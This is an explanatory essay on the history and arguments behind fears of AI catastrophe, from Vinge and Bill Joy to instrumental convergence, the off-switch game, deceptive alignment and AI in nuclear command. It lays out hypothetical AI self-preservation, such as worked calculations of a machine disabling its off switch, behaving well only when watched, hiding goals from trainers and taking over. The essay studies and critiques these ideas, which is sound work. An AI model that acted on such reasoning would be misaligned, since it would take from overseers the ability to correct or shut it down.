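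Vinge thought that built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it much less able than one without them, so competitors would choose the dangerous kind. He also thought that laws against building such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. This argument from competition is less convincing than his argument about the prisoner, because buyers also pay for reliability, and a company that could not trust its machine to follow instructions might prefer a slower one that did. But if one army or company gained a decisive advantage from an unrestricted machine, its rivals would be under great pressure to copy it.

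Vinge feared human extinction but called it just "one possibility", and thought there might be worse ones, such as a world where minds as capable as ours were used as components in larger machines. His best hope was that people would become the superhuman beings themselves, by linking their minds more and more closely to computers. He had expected this route to be safer, but came to doubt it because human beings evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

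### Warwick and the comparison with animals

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, made a simpler argument in *March of the Machines* (1997). He reasoned that people dominate the Earth because they are more intelligent than other animals. Machines may well become more intelligent than people, he argued, and if they do, they will dominate instead. Warwick imagined a future in which machines kept people much as people keep farm animals, so he feared subjection at least as much as extinction.

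Like Turing in 1951, Warwick gave no reason why a more intelligent machine would try to dominate anyone. People will design the machines and can try to choose their goals, whereas animals did not design people. Warwick's version is easier to remember, but Moravec gave a reason why machines might displace people, which was competition.

### Online discussion

People also discussed such machines on computer networks, though "superintelligent" did not always mean a rival to humanity. In April 1984 Ron Newman of Xerox posted a news report, with his own comment, to *net.ai*, a discussion group on the early network Usenet, under the title *Strategic Computing in Electronic News* (Newman, 1984). According to the report, Robert Cooper of DARPA told Congress that the balance of military power could depend on "superintelligent computers" controlling advanced weapons. Newman worried about a new round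 of the arms race, but neither he nor Cooper mentioned machines that might replace people.

By the 1990s, people were discussing the subject on an email list for the Extropians, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* whether people could understand anything about the beings that came after them. Vinge took part, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped develop the technical argument about a machine's goals. List members also shared news of books. In *Moravec's Mind Age*, a message that reached the list, Easton (1997) wrote that the publisher Bantam had cancelled Moravec's next book after Easton had reviewed the manuscript for *Analog*.

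### Reasons to think it would never happen

The mathematician Roger Penrose reviewed Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He complained that Moravec had not told readers which parts were established science and which were speculation. Moravec had estimated the computing power of the human retina from programs that imitate it, then scaled the result up to the size of the brain. Penrose thought too little was known about what the parts of the brain do for the estimate to be very convincing.

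Penrose also objected that Moravec assumed that thinking is computation. The philosopher John Searle rejected that assumption too. He accepted that a computer might in principle simulate a brain and control a robot just as a person would, but he denied that it would be aware of anything. Penrose went further and argued that the brain does something no existing kind of computer could imitate. Some mathematical procedures have a definite result that no computation can produce, and the physical laws at work in the brain might be of that kind. If so, computers would never have real understanding, and people would stay in charge.

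Machines could replace people even if Searle is right. Penrose noticed that Searle's view would allow robots to take over the planet while feeling nothing, which he found a dismal prospect. Penrose's own view would give some reason to doubt that machines could replace people if it were true, but he had shown only that the brain might work this way. A machine may also be able to replace people without understanding what it is doing. For example, Arthur Samuel's draughts program beat him, though nobody claimed that it knew what a game was.

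Other critics thought the task much harder than Moravec did. Vinge described a 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines, where most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years. A minority thought a single nerve cell might do far more computing than people supposed. If so, the computers of the day could have been ten billion times too weak, and Vinge accepted that the Singularity might never happen.

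Moravec repeatedly postponed his date for human-level machines, which gave sceptics some encouragement. In the 1970s he hoped for machines equal to people by the mid-1980s. *Mind Children* put them 40 years away, in the late 2020s, and in 1995 he told Platt 2040. A few years later, he wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. The milestones differ slightly, but over about 25 years his date moved more than 60 years later.

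Joseph Weizenbaum objected on moral grounds, telling Platt that Moravec's *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The comparison is extreme, but it follows from Weizenbaum's belief that some decisions need human wisdom, since Moravec was content to see people lose control of all decisions.

### Bill Joy's article in Wired

These ideas reached a much wider public in April 2000, when *Wired* put them on its cover. The article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), was by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the large computer company Sun Microsystems, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. Joy traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting with Searle when the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined them and said that people would merge with robots. Searle replied that this was impossible because robots could not be conscious.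 Joy had thought such robots belonged in science fiction, and he was shaken to hear Kurzweil, whom he respected, call them a near-term possibility.

Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In one passage, people gradually came to depend on machines because the machines made better decisions. Eventually the decisions would become too complicated for people, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Researchers now call this gradual disempowerment. In the passage's other scenario, a small elite kept control and might kill everyone else or let them die out, since it would no longer need their work. Joy turned the page and found that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but could not dismiss his reasoning.

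Joy found support for this idea in Moravec's book *Robot*. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, which mostly died out within a few thousand years of meeting competitors from the north. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He added that taxes could support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time. Joy also reread Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and now thought its safeguards naive. When he asked Danny Hillis, a computer designer he admired, about the worrying passages, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

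Joy added that robots shared a danger with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, because all three could self-replicate. He wrote that a bomb explodes once, but "one bot can become many". Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and large, secret programmes, whereas a small group with the right knowledge might be able to use the new technologies. Companies were also developing them for profit, and Joy thought there was no profit in publicising the dangers. He wanted people to give up some lines of research.

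Parnas had rejected the missile shield because software was unreliable. Joy, who had struggled throughout his career to make computers reliable, expected people to build the new machines anyway and make mistakes with them. He feared that human extinction might be likely. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. These were personal judgements, and there was no record of similar cases from which to calculate them.

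The agreement among these writers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they read each other. Moravec reviewed Drexler's book for *Technology Review* (*Book Review*, 1986). Vinge relied on Moravec's estimates of computer power and responded to Drexler's proposals, and Joy drew on both Drexler and Moravec. A mistake in Moravec's estimates could have misled several of them.

That October the New Jersey newspaper *U.S. 1* ran an article on Joy under the headline "Star Trek or Terminator?" (Dixon 2000, in *Manifest Technology*). Two other specialists in technology, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, thought people had seen this kind of argument before. They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had promised a nuclear power plant in every home while pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse, and neither had come about. They accused Joy of ignoring how society shapes a technology. The household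 reactor was a poor idea that nobody built, but nuclear weapons were real, and people had avoided a nuclear war partly by taking the danger seriously.

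## How does the later technical argument run, and what does it add?

Between about 2008 and 2019, computer scientists and philosophers turned the scattered warnings of Wiener, Good and Minsky into one argument with separate premises. It describes a machine that works properly and dislikes nobody, yet leaves humanity dead or powerless. It has five steps:

1. A machine can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal.
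2. For most goals, it helps to stay switched on and to acquire resources.
3. People cannot state exactly what they want a machine to do.
4. Even if people reward the right behaviour, training may give the machine a different goal.
5. A capable enough machine could pursue its goal against human resistance, and people might die as a side effect.

Either step 3 or step 4 is enough for the argument, since either would leave a machine with the wrong goal. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out a similar chain and separates it from another route to extinction, in which people use AI to make something like a deadly virus. This second route doesn't require the AI to have a goal of its own.

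### Can a very intelligent machine have a pointless goal?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the first step the *orthogonality thesis*. He argued that intelligence, by which he meant skill at finding means to an end, is roughly independent of final goals. His best-known example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand ethics as well as any philosopher and use that knowledge only to predict what people will do.

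The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts this. In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, she said she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the value that killing everyone is wrong. Some philosophers would support her, because they think anyone who fully understands a moral truth will feel some pull to act on it. But a successful swindler understands what his victims care about without caring about it himself.

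The thesis is only a claim about what is possible. Engineers train current systems on enormous amounts of human writing, and these systems may have decent goals far more often than they would if their goals were chosen at random. So the first step of the argument removes the assurance that greater intelligence will bring good values, but it gives no reason to expect bad ones.

### Why a chess robot would protect its off switch

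The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) simplified the first part of the argument. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, though adults in his audiences had stood up and shouted at him.

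Bostrom used the term *instrumental convergence* for the general claim that machines with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, including survival, resources and better thinking. They would also protect their final goals from change. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would resist being reprogrammed to dislike them, because it would then make fewer.

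A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that a machine's task is worth 1 if it finishes and nothing if it doesn't, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of somebody switching it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, the expected value is

0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

Suppose that it can also disable the switch, at a cost of 0.05 in time and materials. It will then certainly finish, and the value is

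1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

A machine that chooses the option with the higher expected value disables the switch. If disabling it required giving up more than 0.2, the machine would leave it alone, because disabling it only avoids a 20 per cent chance of losing 1. Neither calculation includes fear or pleasure in existing.

The calculation can include the risk of getting caught. If people would notice the tampering 30 per cent of the time and shut the machine down at once, disabling the switch would be worth only 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65, and the machine would do better to leave the switch alone. The same machine with the same goal would disable the switch when nobody was watching, so good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of what a machine would do unsupervised.

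Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador objected in a 2019 article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", that people who expect machines to seek power are projecting human instincts onto them. That is a fair criticism of Skynet in *Terminator 2*, but it doesn't apply to the calculation above, which involves no instinct.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) raises a different objection, that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the moves its programmers defined. However much computing power the program has, it cannot protect its off switch, because no position on the board contains a switch. This is correct for ordinary chess programs, but it is less reassuring about systems that people connect to the internet and ask to run errands, since those systems can take many actions that affect the computers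 they run on.

Builders can also give the machine a reason not to act on these tendencies. Omohundro called them *drives*, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) says that systems will act on them "unless something explicitly contradicts them." In the example, a tampering penalty above 0.15 would make the machine leave the switch alone. But tampering is hard to define. A machine penalized for cutting the wire might instead persuade the operator to go home early, and a rule against that would leave other methods open. Weld and Etzioni encountered the same problem with their softbot in 1994.

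### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give this reasoning a mathematical basis. Their agent moves among a fixed number of states, such as the positions in a video game, and collects a reward that depends on its current state. They asked what a perfect agent would do under most possible arrangements of the rewards.

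In a small invented example, an agent must end up in one of four states and stay there for good. One state is "off", and the agent can reach the other three only by staying on. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the states, and "off" gets the largest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, or 75 per cent, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. With 99 states besides "off", the figure would be 99 per cent.

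Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for much more complicated environments. They defined power as an agent's average ability to collect reward across many different reward functions (rules that assign a reward to each state). Roughly, if one choice keeps open everything that another does and more, then at least half of the possible arrangements of rewards favour keeping the options open. In Pac-Man, for instance, a perfect agent rewarded for where it ends up would usually avoid the ghosts, even if its rewards had nothing to do with the game's score. The results are not true by definition, since in one environment in the paper the move that gives the agent more power is its best move only a third of the time.

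The theorems apply to perfect agents in finite worlds where the agent can always tell which state it is in. Trained systems are far from perfect and see only part of their surroundings. The theorems also give equal weight to every arrangement of rewards, though designers try hard to choose a good one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that they have not proved that a superintelligent machine would seek power. Their suggestion that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

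The philosopher David Thorstad concentrates on that conjecture in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). People often want things that would help them without being willing to do whatever it takes to get them. Money would help Thorstad reach many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, somebody has to show that machines would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would disempower everyone to get it, which is a much stronger claim than that they would avoid being switched off.

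He also tries to discredit the counting method by applying it to a modified version of the small case. Suppose that designers replace the single "off" state with nine harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. Nine of the twelve possible endings are now harmless, so by the same count 75 per cent of reward arrangements lead the agent to count sheep. If the method is sound, designers can make an agent safe by building it a "Dreamland" of this kind. More plausibly, a sensible agent would regard the nine ways of counting sheep as one, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would do.

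Thorstad's best objection is about where goals come from. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the street than to help her, but a decent man's upbringing made it likely that he would want to help. In the same way, a machine's makers shape its goals, so we can infer little about it from the share of all possible goals that favour avoiding shutdown.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends a smaller claim. An agent that can bring about a wider range of results is usually better placed whatever it wants, so power is useful for most goals. But it is often unclear which of two options gives more power. Suppose that ten outcomes are possible. A "veto" lets the agent rule out one and leaves the other nine equally likely. A "boost" raises the chance of one outcome to 3 in 12 and leaves each of the others at 1 in 12. An agent that only wants to avoid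 one outcome should take the veto, because the boost leaves a 1 in 12 chance of it. If the agent instead wants one particular outcome, it should take the boost, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance, compared with 1 in 9 under the veto.

The ambiguity disappears as an agent approaches absolute power, since the ability to bring about anything is useful for almost any goal. So on Tarsney's account the theory predicts most about a machine with a real chance of controlling everything, and much less about one surrounded by rivals of similar strength. One agent's power also need not reduce anyone else's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings.

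### A robot that is unsure what people want

The machine in the switch calculation was certain that its task was worth doing. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot without that certainty. The robot's goal is whatever a particular person wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, or switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

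Suppose that the robot thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once gives

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

Switching itself off gives 0. If it waits, the person will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so waiting gives

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 4 by leaving the decision to the person. It protects its off switch because doing so serves its goal, which is also why the chess robot disables one. Being switched off at random, for example by lightning, would not help it, since lightning is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one.

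The result depends on several assumptions. The robot must aim to benefit the person but be unsure what would do so. The person must know what the action is worth, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) spells out, and decide accordingly. The robot must also lose nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave an example where the assumption about the person fails. A driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school should not give the toddler an off switch.

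To see how much good judgement the person needs, suppose that they make the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time. (This is simpler than the model of human error in the paper.) Waiting is then worth

6 × (1 − *e*) − 4 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*,

which beats acting at once as long as *e* is below 0.4. Now suppose that the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good. Acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so the robot will wait only for somebody who makes fewer than one mistake in a hundred. In this example, the robot defers only to people who are wrong less often than it thinks it might be. If it becomes overconfident, it will stop deferring just when somebody most needs to stop it.

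Designers can't simply make the robot doubtful about everything, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also pointed out that a robot with other ways to learn what people want might disable its off switch, learn what they want, and only then decide what to do. Still, the game describes a machine with its own reason to let people correct it, which Wiener and Good had lacked. Williamson's humanoids had no such reason because they were certain that their service was perfect. But somebody still has to give the robot the goal of benefiting people, and the argument's next two steps give reasons to think this is hard.

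### Asking for the wrong thing, and training the wrong thing

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the story of King Midas much as Wiener used "The Monkey's Paw". Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, then found that he could not eat. Russell also imagines a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test its drugs. Thorstad describes a mild case that happened in a computer simulation. Researchers rewarded a program for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

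In these examples somebody asked for the wrong thing. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a different problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network behaves in ways that earn reward, but it doesn't write the reward into the network as a goal. If several goals would lead to the same behaviour during training, they would earn the same reward, and the network may end up with any of them. The difference shows only later, in circumstances where those goals lead to different actions.

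In a simple game, for example, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys and rewarded it for opening chests, as they intended. The agent also learned to value collecting keys. When they put it in a setting with plenty of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where trees were plentiful, and kept cutting as fast as it could in places where that destroyed the forest. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. Better instructions would not have helped the first agent, because its reward already matched what the researchers wanted.

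Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a machine that understands its own training. If such a machine has acquired a goal its makers did not want, and knows they will retrain it if they find out, it can keep that goal by behaving perfectly until they stop checking. They called this *deceptive alignment*. The machine has the same reason to avoid retraining as to avoid being switched off, since either would stop it from pursuing its goal.

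Thorstad accepts that small errors of both kinds will happen. A machine that aimed to make people drink slightly too much green tea would have a wrong goal, but nobody would mind much. He doubts that catastrophic errors will happen in the same way, and thinks the usual examples involve very simple programs. A language model learns from text on nearly every subject, so it is much less likely to mistake keys for chests. He told GPT-4o, which he admits was far from the best model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

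The test is evidence against Wiener's worry about literal-minded machines, because language models are much better at working out what people mean. It is weaker evidence against deceptive alignment, because a machine with good goals and a machine pretending to have them would give the same reassuring answer. And if goals and intelligence are independent, a machine that can explain why something is wrong may still not want to avoid it. But people should also be cautious about an objection that applies to every possible good answer, since it would mean that no conversation could count as evidence of safety. Researchers would have to study how models behave when they have something to gain, or inspect the networks directly.

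### Could the machine win?

The last step often starts from Good's intelligence explosion. A machine that improves itself rapidly would soon plan, persuade and find weaknesses in computer systems far better than people do, so attempts to shut it down would fail. It could destroy humanity without hating anyone. Minsky once imagined a machine that turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

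One reason for doubt is that survivable failures would probably come before fatal ones. The researcher Rohin Shah expects this, and he expects people to learn from the early failures, as they did when they noticed that some AI systems treated people unfairly and began a great deal of research on fairness. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply that nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how it will fail, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst. That is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that Shah is wrong. A better answer is that people learn only from failures they can see, and a machine that behaves well until it is sure of winning would give them none to learn from. Shah is more likely to be right if such machines are rare, or if clumsy ones act too soon and get caught.

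Sceptics also point out that the conclusion needs every link in the chain to hold. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took this seriously in a 2021 report and gave each link a probability, assuming that the earlier ones held. He put the chance that powerful planning systems would be feasible by 2070 at 65 per cent, and the chance of strong incentives to build them at 80 per cent. He gave 40 per cent to the claim that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. The remaining figures were 65 per cent for some of these systems seeking power on a damaging scale, 40 per cent for their disempowering everyone, and 95 per cent for that being a catastrophe. Multiplied together, they give

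0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The inputs are personal judgements, and splitting an argument into more links tends to make the product smaller. But the exercise shows how somebody can think each step fairly likely and the conclusion unlikely, and still consider a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe intolerable.

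### The 2025 restatement and its critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the conclusion is close to certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods. They make the argument for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Most of their confidence comes from the step about training. They write that engineers grow an AI rather than build it piece by piece, so nobody knows what it will end up wanting.

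Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, so people acquired a taste for sweetness. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. This would have been hard to predict from what evolution selected for alone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's wants to be just as far from what its trainers rewarded, and think that almost none of the strange things it might want would require living, happy people. They also argue that humanity gets only one attempt. Engineers can study and correct a machine that is too weak to escape, but no test could reproduce the circumstances of the first machine strong enough to defeat humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban on such machines, with governments controlling the chips needed to train them.

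The philosopher William MacAskill found the comparison with evolution weak. Engineers can choose the training material, test the results and try again, whereas evolution worked without foresight or any check on what its creatures wanted. He also objected that imperfect goals would not necessarily lead a machine to try to take over. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the book relied on a sudden leap in ability without arguing for one. If machines improve gradually, people can study each generation before they build the next. Defenders of the book replied that its argument does not depend on a leap. Even after slow progress, there will be a first time that a machine could take over if it tried, and lessons from weaker machines may not apply.

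The critics' objection to the argument's certainty is stronger. The sucralose story shows that training can produce unexpected wants, but people also kept many wants that evolution favoured, such as love for their children. One example cannot show that almost nothing a trainer intends will survive. The point about a single attempt is harder to dismiss, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution.

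Other critics do not dispute the premises but object that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as spreading false information and invading privacy. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for one version of this objection, which claims that such talk caused the boom in AI investment. They thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the talk and the boom. The objection is about what people should focus on and does not affect whether the argument is sound.

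### Skynet, Parnas and Moravec compared

The table compares the later argument with three earlier accounts of how computers might bring disaster.

| Step in the later argument | Skynet | Parnas on the missile shield | Moravec on robot successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence does not bring good goals | Nobody discusses it | Not needed, since the software need not be intelligent | He hoped for the opposite, that robots would keep many of our values |
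| Staying on and gaining resources help with most goals | Skynet fights back when people try to unplug it, but the films give no further purpose | Absent | Robots compete for matter and sunlight |
| People cannot state exactly what they want | One possible reading of the first film | Central | A drive to compete outlasts the companies it was meant to serve |
| Training can produce another goal | Absent | Absent, since programmers write the instructions | Partly present, since competition changes what robots want |
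| The machine prevails | It kills three billion people, then loses | No, because the software fails | Yes, and he welcomed it |

The biggest difference between Skynet and the machine in the later argument is that Skynet fights openly. The later machine would have no reason to reveal itself before it could win, and it would not need to be conscious. The generals also give Skynet its missiles, while in the later argument a machine would have reasons to acquire power that nobody gave it.

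Parnas feared a program that would not work, so perfectly reliable software would have greatly weakened his objection. In the later argument, a machine with the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it gets better at reaching that goal. But Parnas shared the later writers' doubts about specifications, and Yudkowsky and Soares make nearly the same complaint about testing as he did, applied to a superintelligence rather than a missile attack.

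Moravec's forecast ends similarly to the later argument, with machines displacing people without any particular wish to hurt them. In his forecast, however, this happens through competition among many firms, so it could happen even if no single machine became strong enough to defeat everyone. The orthogonality thesis undermines the comfort he took in calling the robots our children, since the machines that replaced us could be highly intelligent and care only about making paperclips.

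Most of the premises are older ideas stated more exactly. Wiener and Minsky had explained why wishes granted literally go wrong, Good had described the intelligence explosion, and Vinge had argued that a confined machine could talk its way out. Good's account of learning also came close to Bostrom's thesis, and Samuel had allowed for instrumental goals in 1960. Omohundro added the claim that nearly every goal would lead to the same few instrumental goals, and Turner and colleagues showed under what conditions a similar claim holds.

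The premise about training is the newest. Turing and Good both expected machines to learn from rewards and punishments, but neither asked whether a machine might learn a goal other than the one its teacher rewarded. Few people had reason to ask this in the 1980s, when engineers wrote most AI programs rule by rule. The off-switch game is also new and offers a partial remedy, but only for a robot that already has the right goal.

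## What evidence is there now for each of the old fears?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on all five causes of catastrophe, but its strength varies widely. Some of it shows only that something could happen. Some shows a tendency, meaning that AI systems do something fairly often when researchers set up the right conditions. A little of it records harm to real people or companies, but none of it shows extinction or anything close to it.

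### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A broken chip caused the false alarm of June 1980, and engineers know how to guard against that kind of failure. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on the safety of complex systems for about 40 years, worries more about accidents in which every part works. Her paper *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs sent a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent, as their designers expected. The software, following its specification, treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines.

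In another of her cases, a Navy pilot followed orders to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute a different missile if something blocked the one he had chosen. An antenna was blocking the dummy, so the software fired a live missile instead.

In 2005 the Missile Defense Agency used a method from Leveson's research to look for ways the American missile-defence system might launch an interceptor by mistake. She explains the findings with a fictional system because she could not show the real one. When an operator enters "weapons free", the fire-control computer signals the launch station to get ready if it is tracking at least one active target. Operators choose the rules that make a target inactive, for instance once its predicted time of impact has passed. If they turn all the rules off, an old target stays active indefinitely.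 If someone then entered "weapons free" by accident, the launch station would get ready to fire even though there was nothing to shoot at.

Another flaw involved timing. If the computer readies the launch station and then identifies the target as friendly, it sends a second command to cancel the first. The commands travel on separate channels, so a delay could make them arrive in the wrong order and leave the launch station ready to fire. Engineers who tested each part separately would probably have missed both flaws.

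Leveson concludes that nuclear command should use as little software as possible and no AI. Engineers can't test such complicated systems exhaustively, so they have to specify the requirements carefully and then show why the finished design deserves trust. She does not think anyone can do that for AI now or in the foreseeable future. Her objection still applies to the current generation of language models, which came after she wrote. They are more capable, but they have no full specification, so engineers have even less to check them against than Parnas had for the missile shield.

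The main argument for using AI in warning systems is that it might catch false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says that American early warning already uses semi-automated technology and that AI could improve how the system processes, verifies and presents information. A program that compared every display might well have detected in 1980 that the numbers made no sense. Such a program could learn from the thousands of harmless events that sensors have recorded. But no country has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so the program would have to learn what one looks like from simulations.

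Software faults have caused losses in other fields, but in nuclear command a disaster caused by a faulty AI system is still only a possibility. There is no public account of a nuclear alarm caused by modern AI, though the public did not learn of Petrov's alarm until years afterwards.

### What governments have promised about launch

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it the first such statement by the two countries (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He said neither country had been about to give AI control of its missiles (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*,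 2024).

That promise covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. American law is more specific about how the president's decision is carried out. Under Section 1638 of the *FY2025 NDAA*, the annual defence act, AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". That principle covers the work done by the missile crews who turn the launch keys in *WarGames*.

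Neither text requires people to control the information a president sees before deciding, and Congress welcomed AI as a way to make early-warning networks more secure. Britain and France have gone further, promising to keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes this phrase with approval.

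The General Assembly passed that resolution on 1 December 2025. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that these systems will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

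These votes mean that the nuclear powers have kept the right to decide for themselves what human control requires. They don't show that any of the nine wants a machine to launch its missiles, and the United States, Britain, France and China had each already endorsed human control in some form. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which it said might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control".

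Two scholars from a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese security experts proposed limits on that freedom in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposed that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions, a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He argued that without a shared definition, the two governments could use the same words for very different amounts of machine autonomy. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, which describes their proposals, also quotes a researcher who saw signs that both countries were using AI more deeply in nuclear and related systems.

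In November 2026, China, Russia and the United States were seeking an agreement on human control over nuclear AI around a summit in Shenzhen, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. The article relays the *South China Morning Post* and is not a strong source. It also reports that no nuclear power has given AI the authority to launch, though the United States uses AI for supporting work such as defending nuclear facilities from cyberattack. A bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March would ban AI control of nuclear launch outright, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026).

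Governments may also find automation attractive as a deterrent, as in *Dr. Strangelove*. Experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggest that people find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system backs it, because humans then have less room to back down. They write in the subtitle of *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that AI could make nuclear threats "more effective". A government would have to give up the human control that the promises of 2024 and 2025 were meant to protect in order to gain this advantage.

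### Approving what the machine suggests

A leader can make the final decision and still have little control over it. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could make nuclear war more likely by speeding up a crisis, overwhelming leaders with information and worsening their mental blind spots. In the 1980s, Borning had a similar worry about programs that merged many reports into one picture.

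The effect is easier to observe in ordinary warfare, where armies already use AI to propose targets. With the help of such systems in Gaza, Israeli analysts who had once identified roughly 50 targets in a year could reportedly identify up to 100 in a day, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* Suppose that one officer had to review 100 targets in a ten-hour shift. (The officer and the shift are invented.) Each target would get

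600 minutes ÷ 100 = 6 minutes.

In the 2026 war with Iran, the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools had cut work that once took hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot. An officer who has only seconds to check the result might catch an obvious mistake but could hardly repeat the analysis. An American strike during the war hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. The United States has not said whether it used AI in that strike, so the deaths cannot count as evidence either way.

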